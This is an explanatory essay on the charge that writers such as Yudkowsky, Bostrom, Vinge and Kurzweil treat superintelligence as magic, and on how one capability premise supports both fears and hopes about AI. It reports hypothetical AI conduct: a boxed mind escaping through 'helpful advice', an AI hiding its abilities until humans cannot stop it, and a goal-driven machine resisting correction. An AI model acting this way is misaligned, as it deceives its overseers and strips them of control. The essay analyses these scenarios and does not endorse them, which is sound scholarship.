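# The charge that superintelligence is treated as magic, and what it means for fears and hopes about AI

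## What does it mean to say that superintelligence is treated as magic?

A superintelligence is a mind, usually imagined as a machine, that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) fear that a hostile one would destroy humanity, and hope that a friendly one would cure disease, ageing and poverty. The magic charge is the critics' reply that this fear and this hope rest on the same mistake, which is to treat intelligence as a kind of magic that would let a mind with enough of it do almost anything it can imagine.

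### The words and the people

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) defined a superintelligence as an intellect that far outdoes even the cleverest people at almost everything, from getting on with others to making scientific discoveries and judging wisely. He left open what it is made of and whether it is conscious. Companies and the scientific community can do things that no single person can, but Bostrom argued that they do not qualify. They are not intellects, he wrote, and they do much worse than one human brain at many tasks, such as holding a conversation.

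Bostrom's definition compares a superintelligence with other minds but leaves open what it could accomplish in the world. Most of the dispute about magic concerns that question. The capability premise is that a superintelligence could bring about very large changes in the world, whatever its goals. The goal premise is a separate claim about whether it would want to harm people, help them, or neither.

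In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British mathematician I. J. Good (1965) gave the classic account of how such a mind might come about. Suppose a machine far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so the machine could design a better machine than people can, and that one could design a better one still. Good called the resulting rapid rise an "intelligence explosion", and people still use the term. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes an explosion that needs only better software from one that also needs better chip technology, and from one that needs better chip production as well. Software has the shortest delays, and chip production has the longest because it requires building factories.

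In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function breaks down, often because it goes to infinity. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, used the word for an imagined point at which smarter-than-human minds drive change so fast that people can no longer foresee it. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), he predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and added that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He thought it might come from AI, but also from computer networks that "wake up", people merging closely with their computers, or biologists improving the human brain.

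The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the idea with his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. He expects an AI that can do everything a human can by 2029. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he also expects that by 2045 people will multiply their intelligence a billionfold by merging with their machines.

In 2026 several heads of AI companies began to say that the singularity was already under way. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in July that "we're now, like, in the singularity", and Elon Musk agreed. TechCentral's *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun* (2026) reports their remarks along with the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell's answer, "No, and nor does Altman", and notes that the people who disagree have no shared definition of the term. In October Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told a meeting of the International Monetary Fund that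 the singularity had begun (*In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun*, 2026). He based his case on AI that had begun to work at the frontier of science, sometimes without human help. This is a claim about the pace of change, and it does not commit him to Vinge's view that nobody can see what comes next.

Eliezer Yudkowsky is the writer who comes up most often in this dispute. In 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. At first he wanted to bring about the singularity sooner, but within a year he had begun to worry that high intelligence would not automatically make a machine benevolent. He turned to the problem of friendly AI, his term for a superintelligence whose goals are good for humanity. A singularitarian, in the sense he helped establish, expects a singularity and thinks people should act to make it go well. His *Singularitarian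 Principles* of 2000 describe the event as secular and non-mystical, well before most of his critics brought up magic.

Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson were the main authors of the blog Overcoming Bias from November 2006. According to the EA Forum, Yudkowsky founded the forum LessWrong in 2009, using his posts from the blog as its first material. The writers and readers who gathered around him and the two sites became the rationalist community.

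### Three schools, and a remark about one of them

By 2007 people were using "singularity" to mean several different things, which annoyed Yudkowsky. In a short essay, he sorted these uses into three schools of thought and gave each a modest core claim and a much bolder strong claim (Yudkowsky, 2007).

The accelerating-change school is Kurzweil's. Its core claim is that technological change feeds on itself, so the next few decades will bring more change than the last few. The strong claim adds that this change follows smooth, typically exponential curves, which forecasters can use to predict roughly when AI will arrive. The accuracy of such forecasts is disputed. In 2010 Kurzweil put his own accuracy at 86 percent, but *Machines of Loving Grace* reports that some independent estimates were much lower.

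Yudkowsky named the event-horizon school after the boundary around a black hole from behind which no light returns, and listed Vinge as its advocate. Human brains have produced all progress so far, the core claim runs, so better brains would make a future stranger than most science fiction. The strong claim is that nobody could predict anything about that future. Yudkowsky's illustration was Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997. A person who could always say where Deep Blue would move next would have to play chess as well as Deep Blue, and likewise a person who could say what a superhuman mind would do would have to be at least as intelligent as that mind. (The label is not in Vinge's 1993 essay, as a commenter on the *FAI FAQ draft* on LessWrong pointed out.)

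Yudkowsky placed himself with Good in the intelligence-explosion school. The school's core claim is Good's loop, and its strong claim adds the condition that each improvement in intelligence must set off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. The arithmetic is the same as for a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement sets off only half of another, the total 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never exceeds 2 and the process fizzles out. If each sets off 1.1 others, the fiftieth round produces about 107 improvements for every one in the first, and growth continues until a physical limit stops it.

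Yudkowsky argued that the three core claims support one another but the strong claims conflict. Extending a smooth curve to 2099 means predicting a world that the event-horizon school considers unpredictable, and it assumes a steadier pace than an intelligence explosion would allow.

RationalWiki, a volunteer-written website that sets out to refute pseudoscience and has no tie to the rationalist community, covers the same three schools in its article *Singularity*. The article says that the event-horizon view does "treat transhuman intelligence as some kind of magic". It gives no argument there, but it does give one near the top, where it says that futurists define the singularity as the point beyond which we can know nothing, and then write at great length about what lies beyond it. Such a premise "not only allows but justifies anything", even things that conflict with known science. If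 nobody can foresee what a mind would do, nobody can rule out anything a writer says about it, so the writer can use it in an argument as if it were magic.

This is a fair criticism of the strong claim as Yudkowsky stated it, but it's less fair to Vinge. He did write that people would have to discard their models at the singularity, and that science-fiction authors had run into "an opaque wall across the future". But he still reasoned about what would come afterward. He distinguished a mind that is only faster than a human's ("weak superhumanity") from one of a different quality ("strong superhumanity"), and asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight. He thought the best guesses about the world after the singularity would come from thinking about strong superhumanity, so he didn't believe that all guesses were equally good.

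Getting from the event-horizon view to magic also requires inferring that a superintelligence could do anything from the fact that we cannot tell what it would do. That inference is invalid. A spectator who cannot predict Deep Blue's next move still knows that its bishops will move diagonally.

RationalWiki's remark is also narrower than the charge that other critics make. The article's main objection to Yudkowsky's own school is instead that nobody has any evidence that a mind can keep making itself smarter. A writer in The New Atlantis used the word "magic" more freely, seeing a "transhumanist magic wand" when an optimist about AI dismissed its dangers by saying that he never bets against intelligence.

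### Two complaints in one word

Suppose someone asks how a superintelligence would cure Alzheimer's disease and gets the answer, "It would be intelligent enough to find a way." A critic might call this magical thinking for either of two reasons.

One form of the charge is that appealing to superintelligence explains nothing. Saying that it will cure Alzheimer's puts the word "intelligence" where an account of the cure should go. The psychologist Steven Pinker calls intelligence conceived this way a "miraculous elixir". The technology writer Kevin Kelly made a related argument on his blog The Technium in 2017, that intelligence has many dimensions and so "smarter than humans" has no meaning. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* quotes two University of Sydney professors, Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, who make much the same point about current AI. They see "no single ladder" for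 humans and machines to climb, because AI far exceeds people at some tasks and is hopeless at others that any child can do.

Those accused of treating superintelligence as magic do define intelligence. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon (2012) adopted Yudkowsky's description of it as optimization power divided by resources used, meaning how well an agent can steer the world towards what it prefers, across many kinds of task, with a given amount of resources. This partly answers Kelly, since it requires only results in many fields and not a single inner quantity. But if intelligence is the ability to get results, then a more intelligent machine gets more results by definition, and the hard question becomes whether anyone could build a machine with that much intelligence, in medicine as well as in chess.

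The other complaint is that the answer overrates intelligence. Even if we know what "intelligence" means, a very intelligent machine might still be unable to cure Alzheimer's, or to do it soon, because cures also take experiments, equipment and time. Kelly also made this point when he called intelligence only one factor in progress. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expects a great deal from AI, but he made a similar point when he wrote that intelligence is not "magic fairy dust".

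In *Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For “Magic” Is Pretty Low*, a blogger called Expertium accepts that no mind can override the laws of physics but thinks people are far too quick to call things magic. His first example is Trevor Rainbolt, who is known for working out where photographs were taken and who correctly placed a picture of nothing but blue sky in Indonesia. The example shows that a feat can look impossible when it isn't. But Rainbolt only had to recognise something, whereas a cure for Alzheimer's would have to work in a patient.

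An answer to one of the two complaints may not answer the other. Sailors took lemon juice against scurvy for more than a century before anyone isolated vitamin C, so a remedy can work even when the explanation for it is empty. An engineer may also be able to explain exactly how a chess program picks its moves and still be wrong to think that it could run a hospital.

### Four versions of the capability premise

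Anyone who says that a writer overrates intelligence ought to say what power the writer has claimed for it. People on both sides move between claims of very different sizes, often within a page. The following sorting is this reference's own. A superintelligence could do:

1. anything imaginable;
2. anything that physics allows;
3. such things quickly and with few resources;
4. enough to defeat humanity.

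In the Alzheimer's example, version 1 puts no limit on the cure except the storyteller's imagination. The machine might heal every patient on Earth at the same instant from a single room, even though no signal can travel faster than light. Expertium's concession about physics already rules out this version.

According to version 2, if a physically possible drug or procedure would stop the disease, a superintelligence could eventually find and make it. This claim sets no limit on time or money, so it would still be true if the work required forty years, several new factories and trials on a hundred thousand volunteers. It would also be true if some of the damage could never be repaired, because it covers only what is possible.

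Version 3 adds the deadline and the budget. The cure arrives within weeks, from published papers and a few experiments in a rented laboratory. This claim has to deal with bottlenecks, the steps that more thinking does not speed up and that therefore limit how fast the whole project can go. Alzheimer's develops over years, so a trial that waits to see whether patients decline will take years too, however clever the person in charge. Someone who holds version 2 can accept that wait, but someone who holds version 3 has to explain how the machine would avoid it, for instance by predicting the trial's result well enough that nobody needs to run it.

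Version 4 is about a contest, where what matters is what the other side can do. It implies nothing about whether a machine could cure Alzheimer's. A machine might be able to defeat humanity and still understand the disease no better than today's neurologists do. Another might be able to cure it, given forty years of cooperation from hospitals and volunteers, but be unable to stop people who decided in the first week to switch it off.

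## What did singularitarian and rationalist writers say intelligence could do?

People who make the magic charge often attribute version 1, that a superintelligence could do anything imaginable, to writers who say they believe something weaker. The texts date from 1965 to 2025, and their claims vary widely in strength. A useful test of whether a writer holds version 1 is whether they think a superintelligence would outrun light, even though nothing in known physics can.

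### Good and Vinge

Good claimed the least, since his argument only requires an ultraintelligent machine to design better machines. Much of his paper deals with memory, meaning and groups of brain cells, and he presented it as an attempt to take "more of the magic out of the brain". His hopes for minds that far exceed our own were mild. He thought such machines "could even make useful political and economic suggestions", according to a collection of quotations at Roanoke College.

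Good also wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. That comes close to version 3, because people could stop inventing only if the machine supplied the inventions they wanted reasonably soon. The docility condition hints at version 4, but Good didn't say what a machine that wasn't docile would do. Vinge complained that Good had failed to pursue the "most disturbing consequences" of his idea.

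Vinge expected developments that people had thought were a million years away, if possible at all, to arrive within a century. He also argued that nobody could keep a superhuman mind locked up. If you were confined to your house by masters who thought a million times more slowly than you, he wrote, then over some years of your own time you could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would also set you free.

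This is a small-scale case of version 4, and the arithmetic makes it less obvious than it sounds. Five years for the prisoner is about two and a half minutes for the jailers. The prisoner could plan those two and a half minutes very carefully, but would also have to wait more than eleven days for each second of the jailers' reply.

Vinge's hopes were as large as his fears. He imagined a willing slave with a thousand times its owner's abilities, and a world "filled with benevolent gods". But he thought that rules strict enough to make such a mind safe would also make it clearly less able than an unrestricted one, so competition would favour the more dangerous kind. He also wrote that the singularity might not happen. If computer hardware stopped improving in the early 2000s, the result would look like a golden age but would also be the end of progress. Vinge therefore held versions 3 and 4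 and described them in religious language, but he did not say that a superintelligence could break physical laws.

### Yudkowsky's early claims

In November 1996, when he was seventeen, Yudkowsky announced an essay called *Staring into the Singularity* to the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people who hoped to overcome human limits through technology. In his summary, he promised to impress on readers "the utter incomprehensibility of beings smarter than human" and urged them to reach the singularity as fast as possible. A commenter on LessWrong's *Timeline of major Eliezer Yudkowsky publications* could find no copy earlier than one updated in 2000, so some of the surviving wording may be later than 1996.

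The essay opens by supposing that computing speed doubles with every two years of research, and that AIs as capable as people take over the research. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. These times add up to four years (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …), by which point the speed has doubled infinitely many times. No computer made of matter could do that, so if the calculation is a literal forecast, it belongs to version 1. Papworth (2005), in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, quoted the opening alongside an old joke that Elvis impersonators, at their current rate of growth, would make up a third of the world's population by 2019.

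A later passage by Yudkowsky has been remembered for longer, partly because Kurzweil quoted it in *The Singularity Is Near*. Yudkowsky wrote that there are "no hard problems", only problems that are hard at a certain level of intelligence. He claimed that a slight increase in intelligence would turn some problems from impossible to obvious, and that a substantial increase would do this for all of them. The word "all" makes this a very strong claim, because it rules out problems that stay hard because the necessary data don't exist or because they can't be solved.

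Yudkowsky did try to explain what he meant by "smarter". In a message to the same list that December, he quoted the essay's definition of smartness as a measure of what a mind finds obvious, what it finds obvious in retrospect, what it can understand and what it can invent. He then described a "Perceptual Transcend", a step up that makes everything a mind could once invent obvious to it. A mind one step above ours would take in all human knowledge at a glance, as we take in a picture. He thought enough computing power would make this fairly easy to build, and remarked that he had come up with the idea in about thirty seconds.

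On the list, Damien Sullivan (1996), in *PHIL: Counter-Yudkowsky*, objected that all this gave no reason to believe in minds that people could never understand. Yudkowsky called such minds Powers, a word from Vinge's fiction. Sullivan argued that a person with paper and enough time can carry out any computation, so a Power would differ from us as a computer with a large memory differs from one with a small memory, not as a computer differs from a wristwatch. Yudkowsky replied that someone who had lost the part of the brain that handles vision could understand an Escher drawing, but only as a kind of logic puzzle. In the same way, he argued, a Power might casually invent things that would take a person billions of lifetimes to follow.

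Two years later, Yudkowsky (1998) gave a more technical answer in *Singularity Analysis*. He described a process that no machine with fewer than a quintillion (10¹⁸) internal states could reproduce. He argued that a person with unlimited paper could work through it step by step, but that a brain with about 10¹⁴ connections could not grasp what the whole process was doing. This is a reasonable argument that some things would be beyond our comprehension. It doesn't show that a superintelligence would have any particular power over the world, because a process can be too complicated for anyone to understand and still achieve nothing.

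*Singularity Analysis*, subtitled "A Series of Educated Guesses", is both wilder and more careful than the 1996 essay. It lists things that the singularity will "definitely" eliminate, including evolution, game theory and "macroscopic physics". Yudkowsky's example shows that by "macroscopic physics" he meant the everyday world of objects. A basketball in flight uses septillions of particles to trace a curve that a simple calculation would give. A superintelligence would turn the ball into a computer that simulates a ball, with nearly all its capacity left over for other work. The laws of physics would still hold, and the same passage mentions, as a fact about the universe, that objects have to travel slower than light. The example is an extreme form of versions 2 and 3.

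Yudkowsky discussed bottlenecks carefully in his reply to the philosopher Max More, who expected human-level AI but doubted that it would jump straight to superintelligence. His rough model has three quantities: power, which is the hardware an AI runs on; efficiency, which is how much intelligence it gets out of that hardware; and intelligence, which lets it rewrite its code to be more efficient. The outcome depends on the slope de/di, the gain in efficiency *e* from each gain in intelligence *i*. If the slope is steep enough, the AI keeps improving itself. If it is close to zero, the AI gets stuck, and more hardware arrives only as fast as the chip industry can make it, until the AI is clever enough to improve the chips itself.

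He expected an AI to get stuck somewhere below human level and then quickly surpass it. If it stalled at human level instead, he thought the delay could last ten years at most. But he conceded several times that More "could be right", and he didn't put much weight on his claim about where the last bottleneck would be. He called a hard upper limit on intelligence "not plausible".

In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky (2000) told singularitarians to respect the boundary between technology and magic. He counted pressing a button as technology and chanting a spell as magic. This rule excludes rituals but doesn't limit what technology can do. A few pages later, he held out the prospect of growth "without end" for every human being, over more years than anyone could name. He called this the Apotheosis, which means becoming a god, and added that it might be unattainable.

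His own later account is the clearest evidence that he once held version 1. In *My Childhood Death Spiral*, Yudkowsky (2008) recalled coming across the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1996 and falling into what he calls a happy death spiral, in which each good thing a person believes about an idea makes the next one easier to believe. He suggested that he might have crossed the line when he became sure that the speed of light would be no barrier to a superintelligence. In 2008 he still thought of intelligence as the lever that moves worlds, but he now saw it as "something embedded within physics". He thought a superintelligence would travel faster than light if the true laws of physics allowed it and not otherwise, and he wouldn't bet on it.

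### Kurzweil and Harry Potter

Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* was published between Yudkowsky's early essays and his retraction. Kurzweil had loved stage magic as a child, and he opens the book by comparing technology with it. He predicts that within a few decades technology will deliver essentially all the magic in the Harry Potter novels, some in virtual reality and some in the physical world using microscopic machines. He makes an exception for travelling back in time, which he calls more dubious.

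The prediction has a mechanism behind it, since the rest of the book describes the computers, gene therapies and tiny robots that are supposed to bring it about. It also has dates, which make it a version 3 claim and let people check it. Kurzweil comes closest to version 1 when he writes that in the far future intelligence will spread from Earth and fill the universe. He says that how long this takes depends on whether the speed of light is really a fixed limit. He mentions hints that there may be subtle ways around it, and says that if these exist, a future civilization will be able to exploit them.

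Kurzweil's "if" technically keeps him within version 2, but he raises the possibility of an exception to known physics at the point where his story would go faster with one. His 2005 writing gives critics a better example of a well-known author treating intelligence as nearly unlimited than anything Yudkowsky has written since.

### Yudkowsky on the power of intelligence

Yudkowsky put his mature view most vividly in *The Power of Intelligence* (2007), an essay that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) publishes. In it, he imagines an observer who has watched animals evolve teeth, shells and venom for hundreds of millions of years. When the first humans appear, soft creatures with weak fingers, someone suggests to the observer that they will one day melt metal, alter DNA and fly between continents. The observer finds each idea absurd, objecting, for example, that human fingers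 are far too big to touch a molecule of DNA and that evolution would take at least ten million years to produce a flying human.

Yudkowsky concludes that a mind can find "a road to the seemingly impossible", and then lists promises, including cures for cancer and ageing. He acknowledges that the list sounds wrong because it is hard to imagine one trick doing so many different things. But he writes that one trick, intelligence, has already cured smallpox and built aeroplanes, and that we can see that it works without understanding how.

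This is a fairly good argument for version 2. People have done many things that looked impossible from outside, and there are probably more that nobody has done yet. The argument supports version 3 less well. Human brains were about their present size for well over a hundred thousand years before anyone flew, so a mind can be capable of something and still take a very long time to achieve it. Yudkowsky's observer underestimates the speed of thought because he can compare it only with evolution. A reader who compares a future AI with human thought could likewise underestimate its speed, or could overcorrect and overestimate it.

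In 2008 Yudkowsky and Hanson argued on Overcoming Bias about the speed of an intelligence explosion. Hanson began by imagining a company, UberTool, that plans to use its own tools to make better tools until it can take over most of the world's industries. He asked what would convince an investor that it had even a tiny chance. Yudkowsky answered that the company would have to be doing something as impressive as the invention of animal brains or human brains. He thought a self-improving AI would meet that standard.

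His post *…Recursion, Magic* gives several reasons why such an AI might make sudden leaps, the last of which is "magic", though he says he doesn't mean the supernatural kind. He writes that Victorians asked about the future would have talked about flying machines and gigantic engines, but hardly any would have thought of nanotechnology, the building of devices out of individual molecules. People have also done things that earlier people believed the laws of physics ruled out, such as turning lead into gold. Humans did all of this, and he compares how a smarter mind's feats might seem to us with how a gun must seem to a wolf.

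The post tells readers to expect surprises, some of them large, but gives no reason to expect one in any particular place. The Victorians would have been astonished by nanotechnology, and by how little the speed of passenger aircraft changed after 1960.

### Strong uncontainability

Seven years later, Yudkowsky (2015) defined this sense of "magic" in *Cognitive uncontainability*. He called an agent uncontainable when we can't hold all its possible strategies in our heads. A chess program is uncontainable on the board for a beginner, who can't imagine everything it might play. But the beginner can easily contain it in the wider world, because it won't knock the board over.

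Strong uncontainability also requires the agent to know facts that we lack and use them in its plans, so that we wouldn't expect a plan to work even if we saw it in full. Yudkowsky's example is a person in the eleventh century who wants to cool a house. This person might think of running water from a nearby stream through the rooms, and would certainly understand that solution.

Suppose the same person then sees an exact drawing of an air conditioner. A pump squeezes a gas, which makes it hot. The hot gas passes through pipes outside the house, gives up its heat to the air and turns into a liquid. The liquid then goes through a narrow valve into low-pressure pipes indoors, where it evaporates, becomes very cold and draws heat out of the room. Every step depends on the relation between pressure and temperature, and the pump runs on electricity. Somebody who knows about neither will see a box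 of metal tubes, and might build the machine perfectly from the drawing while having no reason to expect cold air.

The probability that the plan works is low given the plan and everything the medieval homeowner knows, but high once we add the missing physics. Being cleverer or thinking for longer wouldn't move the homeowner from the low estimate to the high one unless it led them to the missing facts.

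Whether a superintelligence would stand in this relation to us is a separate question, and Yudkowsky gave arguments on both sides. In favour, he pointed out that some subjects, such as human psychology, are rich and only partly understood. The tricks people have already found for influencing each other were often surprising, so there are probably more. He also argued from history that people in the tenth century couldn't have contained people from the twentieth, although both had the same kind of brain, and that it would be a strange coincidence if ours were the first generation to know the true laws of the universe.

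His counterargument was that we know some subjects very well. We have measured the rules of chemistry precisely and understand why they hold, so we can be confident that no mind, however clever, will turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. (Physicists have done it with nuclear reactions, so in 2008 he could use the same feat as an example of the impossible coming true.) He also appealed to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that we see no sign of anyone else in such a large and old universe. If faster-than-light travel were possible, visitors could have reached us more easily, and their absence would be harder to explain. That is weak evidence that even the most advanced minds can't travel faster than light.

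Yudkowsky also conceded that no agent can be strongly uncontainable in everything. A person who knows the basic strategy can always draw at tic-tac-toe, even against a perfect player. He added that this holds only while the machine is confined to the game. If it could turn its circuits into a radio transmitter and get onto the internet, it could offer a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its opponent. He left open how safe a sealed computer with almost no output would be, asking whether the highest reasonable confidence in its safety was nearer 20 or 80 percent.

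The definition improves on the loose talk of the 1990s because it specifies what has to be true for a mind to seem magical and identifies cases where it isn't. The air conditioner example also answers a common objection, that a superintelligence couldn't do something if nobody can describe how it would. But the example works because we already know that air conditioners cool houses. An eleventh-century homeowner who was also shown a drawing of a perpetual-motion machine would find it just as baffling and just as promising, and would have no way to tell which machine works. We are in the same position with plans that a superintelligence might find, so strong uncontainability is a reason to be less sure of what is impossible, but it doesn't show that any given feat is possible.

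In 2017 the deep-learning researcher François Chollet argued in an essay that an intelligence explosion was impossible. He complained that its proponents treated intelligence as a superpower that gave its owners "almost supernatural" abilities to shape their surroundings. Yudkowsky replied in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) that this is a good description of a human from the perspective of a chimpanzee. He then repeated the air conditioner example with a homeowner from 1517. He gave "strong cognitive uncontainability" as the technical term and called "magic" a metaphor for it, adding that the people of 2017 had not done anything supernatural.

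In the same reply, Yudkowsky also said he knew of no major technical writer in the field, himself and Bostrom included, who had ever claimed that a mind could solve problems independently of its environment. He argued that human intelligence is general enough for people to walk on the Moon, but that it works there because the Moon obeys the same laws as the Earth. It would fail in a universe where the future had no regular connection with the past.

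The chimpanzee comparison is a good answer to the word "supernatural", but it assumes that a clever machine would be as far above us as we are above chimpanzees, which Chollet disputed. He had pointed to children who grew up in the wild and never acquired language as evidence that much of a human brain's power comes from the society around it. If he is right, chimpanzees are baffled by our civilization as much as by our brains, and a clever machine would not automatically have the same advantage over us.

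### From superpowers to extinction

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) is the most systematic statement of the capability premise. Bostrom writes that if we learned that some future AI would have an IQ of 6,455, we would have no idea what it could actually do. He therefore replaces a single measure of intelligence with six tasks, and says that a system that does one of them well enough has the corresponding "superpower".

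The six abilities Bostrom lists are improving its own intelligence, planning strategy, manipulating people, hacking computers, researching technology and producing wealth. An AI doesn't need them all at the start. One that is very good at improving its own intelligence can acquire the rest, and one that is good at hacking can steal computing power and money. In Bostrom's scenario, an AI improves itself, hides its abilities while it prepares, and acts openly once people can no longer stop it, perhaps with weapons it has built using nanotechnology.

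This is version 4, and Bostrom reaches it without relying on version 1. He accepts physics, including the speed of light as a limit, when he estimates how much of the universe a superintelligence could eventually use. He calculates that probes travelling at half the speed of light could reach about 6 × 10¹⁸ stars before the expansion of the universe carried the rest out of range, and that probes travelling at 99 percent of it could reach about 2 × 10²⁰.

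"Superpower" is still an unfortunate word for being very good at a task. Bostrom's definition makes it fairly tame, but it also builds success into the term. If having the social manipulation superpower means being good enough at manipulation to get what one wants, then an AI that has it can persuade people by definition. Bostrom's list of six superpowers doesn't settle whether extra intelligence would produce that degree of skill.

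In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, every human being will die. They divide intelligence into predicting the world and steering it, and define a superintelligence as a mind much better than any human at almost every problem of either kind, at least where there is room to do substantially better than people.

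With that last condition, Yudkowsky and Soares concede the point about tic-tac-toe. Their argument then depends on whether there is plenty of room in the fields that would decide a conflict, such as biology, engineering and persuasion. They support this largely by analogy, comparing people facing a superintelligence to the Aztecs who met Spanish soldiers with guns and couldn't have guessed that a stick pointed from a distance might kill them. They also tell a long story about an AI that escapes from its makers and causes human extinction, but they say that real events would unfold differently, and they are far more confident that humanity would lose than about how it would happen.

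The book asserts version 4 without reservation. It also asserts much of version 3, since its AI has to get ahead of human society before people react. It doesn't use version 1. The Spaniards won with guns, horses, disease and many local allies, none of which broke a law of nature.

### Is the attribution fair?

As a teenager, Yudkowsky held version 1 (that intelligence can do anything imaginable), at least about the speed of light. He had given it up by 2008, and has since described everything he wrote in 2002 or earlier as completely obsolete. Kurzweil entertained the idea in 2005. A critic who accuses today's writers of believing it is therefore attacking a position that its best-known holder abandoned long ago.

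But nearly every writer after Good has held version 3, version 4 or both, and nobody has withdrawn them. Anyone who thinks these versions also overrate intelligence is criticising something the writers believe, and the writers can't answer by pointing out that they accept the laws of physics.

These writers have also made the misunderstanding easy. Readers remember the passages about benevolent gods, superpowers and guns among wolves, and stories such as Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message*, in which very fast thinkers learn an astonishing amount from very little data. Yudkowsky used the word "magic" in a heading in 2008 and had to explain nine years later that it was a metaphor. The more cautious passages are less well remembered. In their 2012 paper, Muehlhauser and Salamon declined to tell detailed stories about the future, because a story with many steps is improbable even when each step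 is likely. (Ten steps with a 90 percent chance each have about a 35 percent chance of all coming true.) They also declined to assume that computers would keep improving at their old pace, or that a faster computer would think faster.

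## How can one belief support both the fear and the hope?

In 1996 Yudkowsky urged people to reach the singularity as fast as possible, and in 2025 he argued that building a superintelligence would kill everyone. He believed all along that a superintelligence would be enormously powerful, but he changed his mind about what goals it would have.

### Two arguments with the same first step

Written out in full, the argument for the fear is:

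1. A superintelligence could bring about very large changes in the world, whatever its goals (the capability premise).
2. Its goals would leave no room for people, because it would be hostile or indifferent to them (the goal premise).
3. So a superintelligence would destroy humanity.

The argument for the hope is:

1. A superintelligence could bring about very large changes in the world, whatever its goals (the same capability premise).
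2. Its goals would be good for people (a different goal premise).
3. So a superintelligence would put an end to disease, ageing and poverty.

Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, argued for both the hope and the fear within a few pages, and both arguments assume a machine with the same abilities. He expected a superintelligence to quickly develop many technologies, including the elimination of ageing and disease, and weapons that could probably disarm a nuclear power. He also imagined a superintelligence whose only goal was to make as many paperclips as possible, and which would turn first the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories.

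The paperclip machine is not hostile to people. Yudkowsky made the same point in a 2025 interview, saying that builders who put up a skyscraper on top of an ant heap aren't trying to kill the ants. The computer scientist Cal Newport discusses the interview in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*

Bostrom also argued that either kind of goal would last. Suppose a mind wants X and considers changing itself into a mind that wants Y. It can see that the change would make X less likely, so it has a reason not to make it. A friendly machine would therefore stay friendly, just as a true friend wouldn't choose to become someone who wants to hurt you. For the same reason, the paperclip machine would resist anyone who tried to correct it. Bostrom limited this argument to minds with one clearly defined top goal, and he doubted that people have one.

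He also described less clear-cut outcomes. A superintelligence might serve only the group that built it, or create a world that looks desirable but has permanently lost something people need to flourish. Even so, he concluded in 2003 that the safest course was to build a superintelligence as soon as possible, with great care, because a friendly one could protect people from other dangers, such as weapons made with nanotechnology.

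Some supporters of the singularity thought in detail about what would happen if the hope came true. In *Singularity Fun Theory*, Yudkowsky (2002) asked whether people who lived for a million years would get bored. He argued that a cleverer mind tires of each puzzle sooner but can also understand many more puzzles, so it need never run out of new ones. He also worried that in a world without danger, nobody would get the chance to save a loved one's life. Technology Liberation Front's *Singularity Summit 09* (2009) quotes a passage in which the Singularity Institute wrote of supporters who felt they had "the chance to win a victory for humanity".

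Heads of AI companies tend to talk about medicine instead. Sam Altman thinks AI will cure all diseases. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, said on the American programme *60 Minutes* in 2025 that the end of disease might be within reach in the next decade or so.

Some people express the hope and the fear together. In November 2026 Alexander Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that AI could soon contribute more than anyone else to progress in nearly every field. In the same post, which Common Dreams reported on, he warned that people might lose control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are.

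### The giant cheesecake fallacy

Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* separated the task of building a mind from the question of whether that mind would help or harm the world. In a chapter for a 2008 book on global catastrophic risks, Yudkowsky (2006) later named the mistake of conflating the two.

The giant cheesecake fallacy is to conclude that a mind will do something because it could, without considering its motive. For example, someone might reason that the size of the cheesecake you can make depends on your intelligence, so a superintelligence could make cheesecakes as big as cities, and the future will therefore be full of giant cheesecakes. That conclusion doesn't follow without a reason to think the superintelligence would want to make them.

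Yudkowsky gave three example arguments. An AI could wipe out humanity, so we shouldn't build one. An AI could develop medicines that would save millions of lives, so we should build one. An AI could do every job better than people can, so we will have nothing to do and will starve or watch television. Each argument depends on the unstated assumption that the AI would decide to do what it could do.

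He found the same gap in a common objection to friendly AI, which is that a machine able to rewrite its own code would remove any good goals its makers had given it. He agreed that it could, but said he would not knowingly take a pill that made him enjoy murder.

In 2012 the philosopher Colin Allen replied to a later version of the chapter, which Yudkowsky published as *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*. Allen took him to mean that anyone who predicts a strongly utopian or dystopian outcome commits the fallacy. This reading is too broad, because Yudkowsky applied the label only to arguments that offer no support for the missing step. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Soares predict an extremely dystopian outcome, but they support the missing step by arguing at length, perhaps wrongly, that today's training methods would not give an AI the goals its makers intended.

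Allen's other complaint, which has more to do with magic, is that Yudkowsky asks readers to flash forward to a time when an AI is superhumanly intelligent but gives no clue how it got there.

In the cheesecake story, Yudkowsky asks whether the superintelligence would want to bake, but he accepts the opening claim that the size of a cheesecake depends on the baker's intelligence. It also depends on the oven and on how much cream cheese the baker can get. A critic who thinks people treat intelligence as magic would object to that claim before asking about motive.

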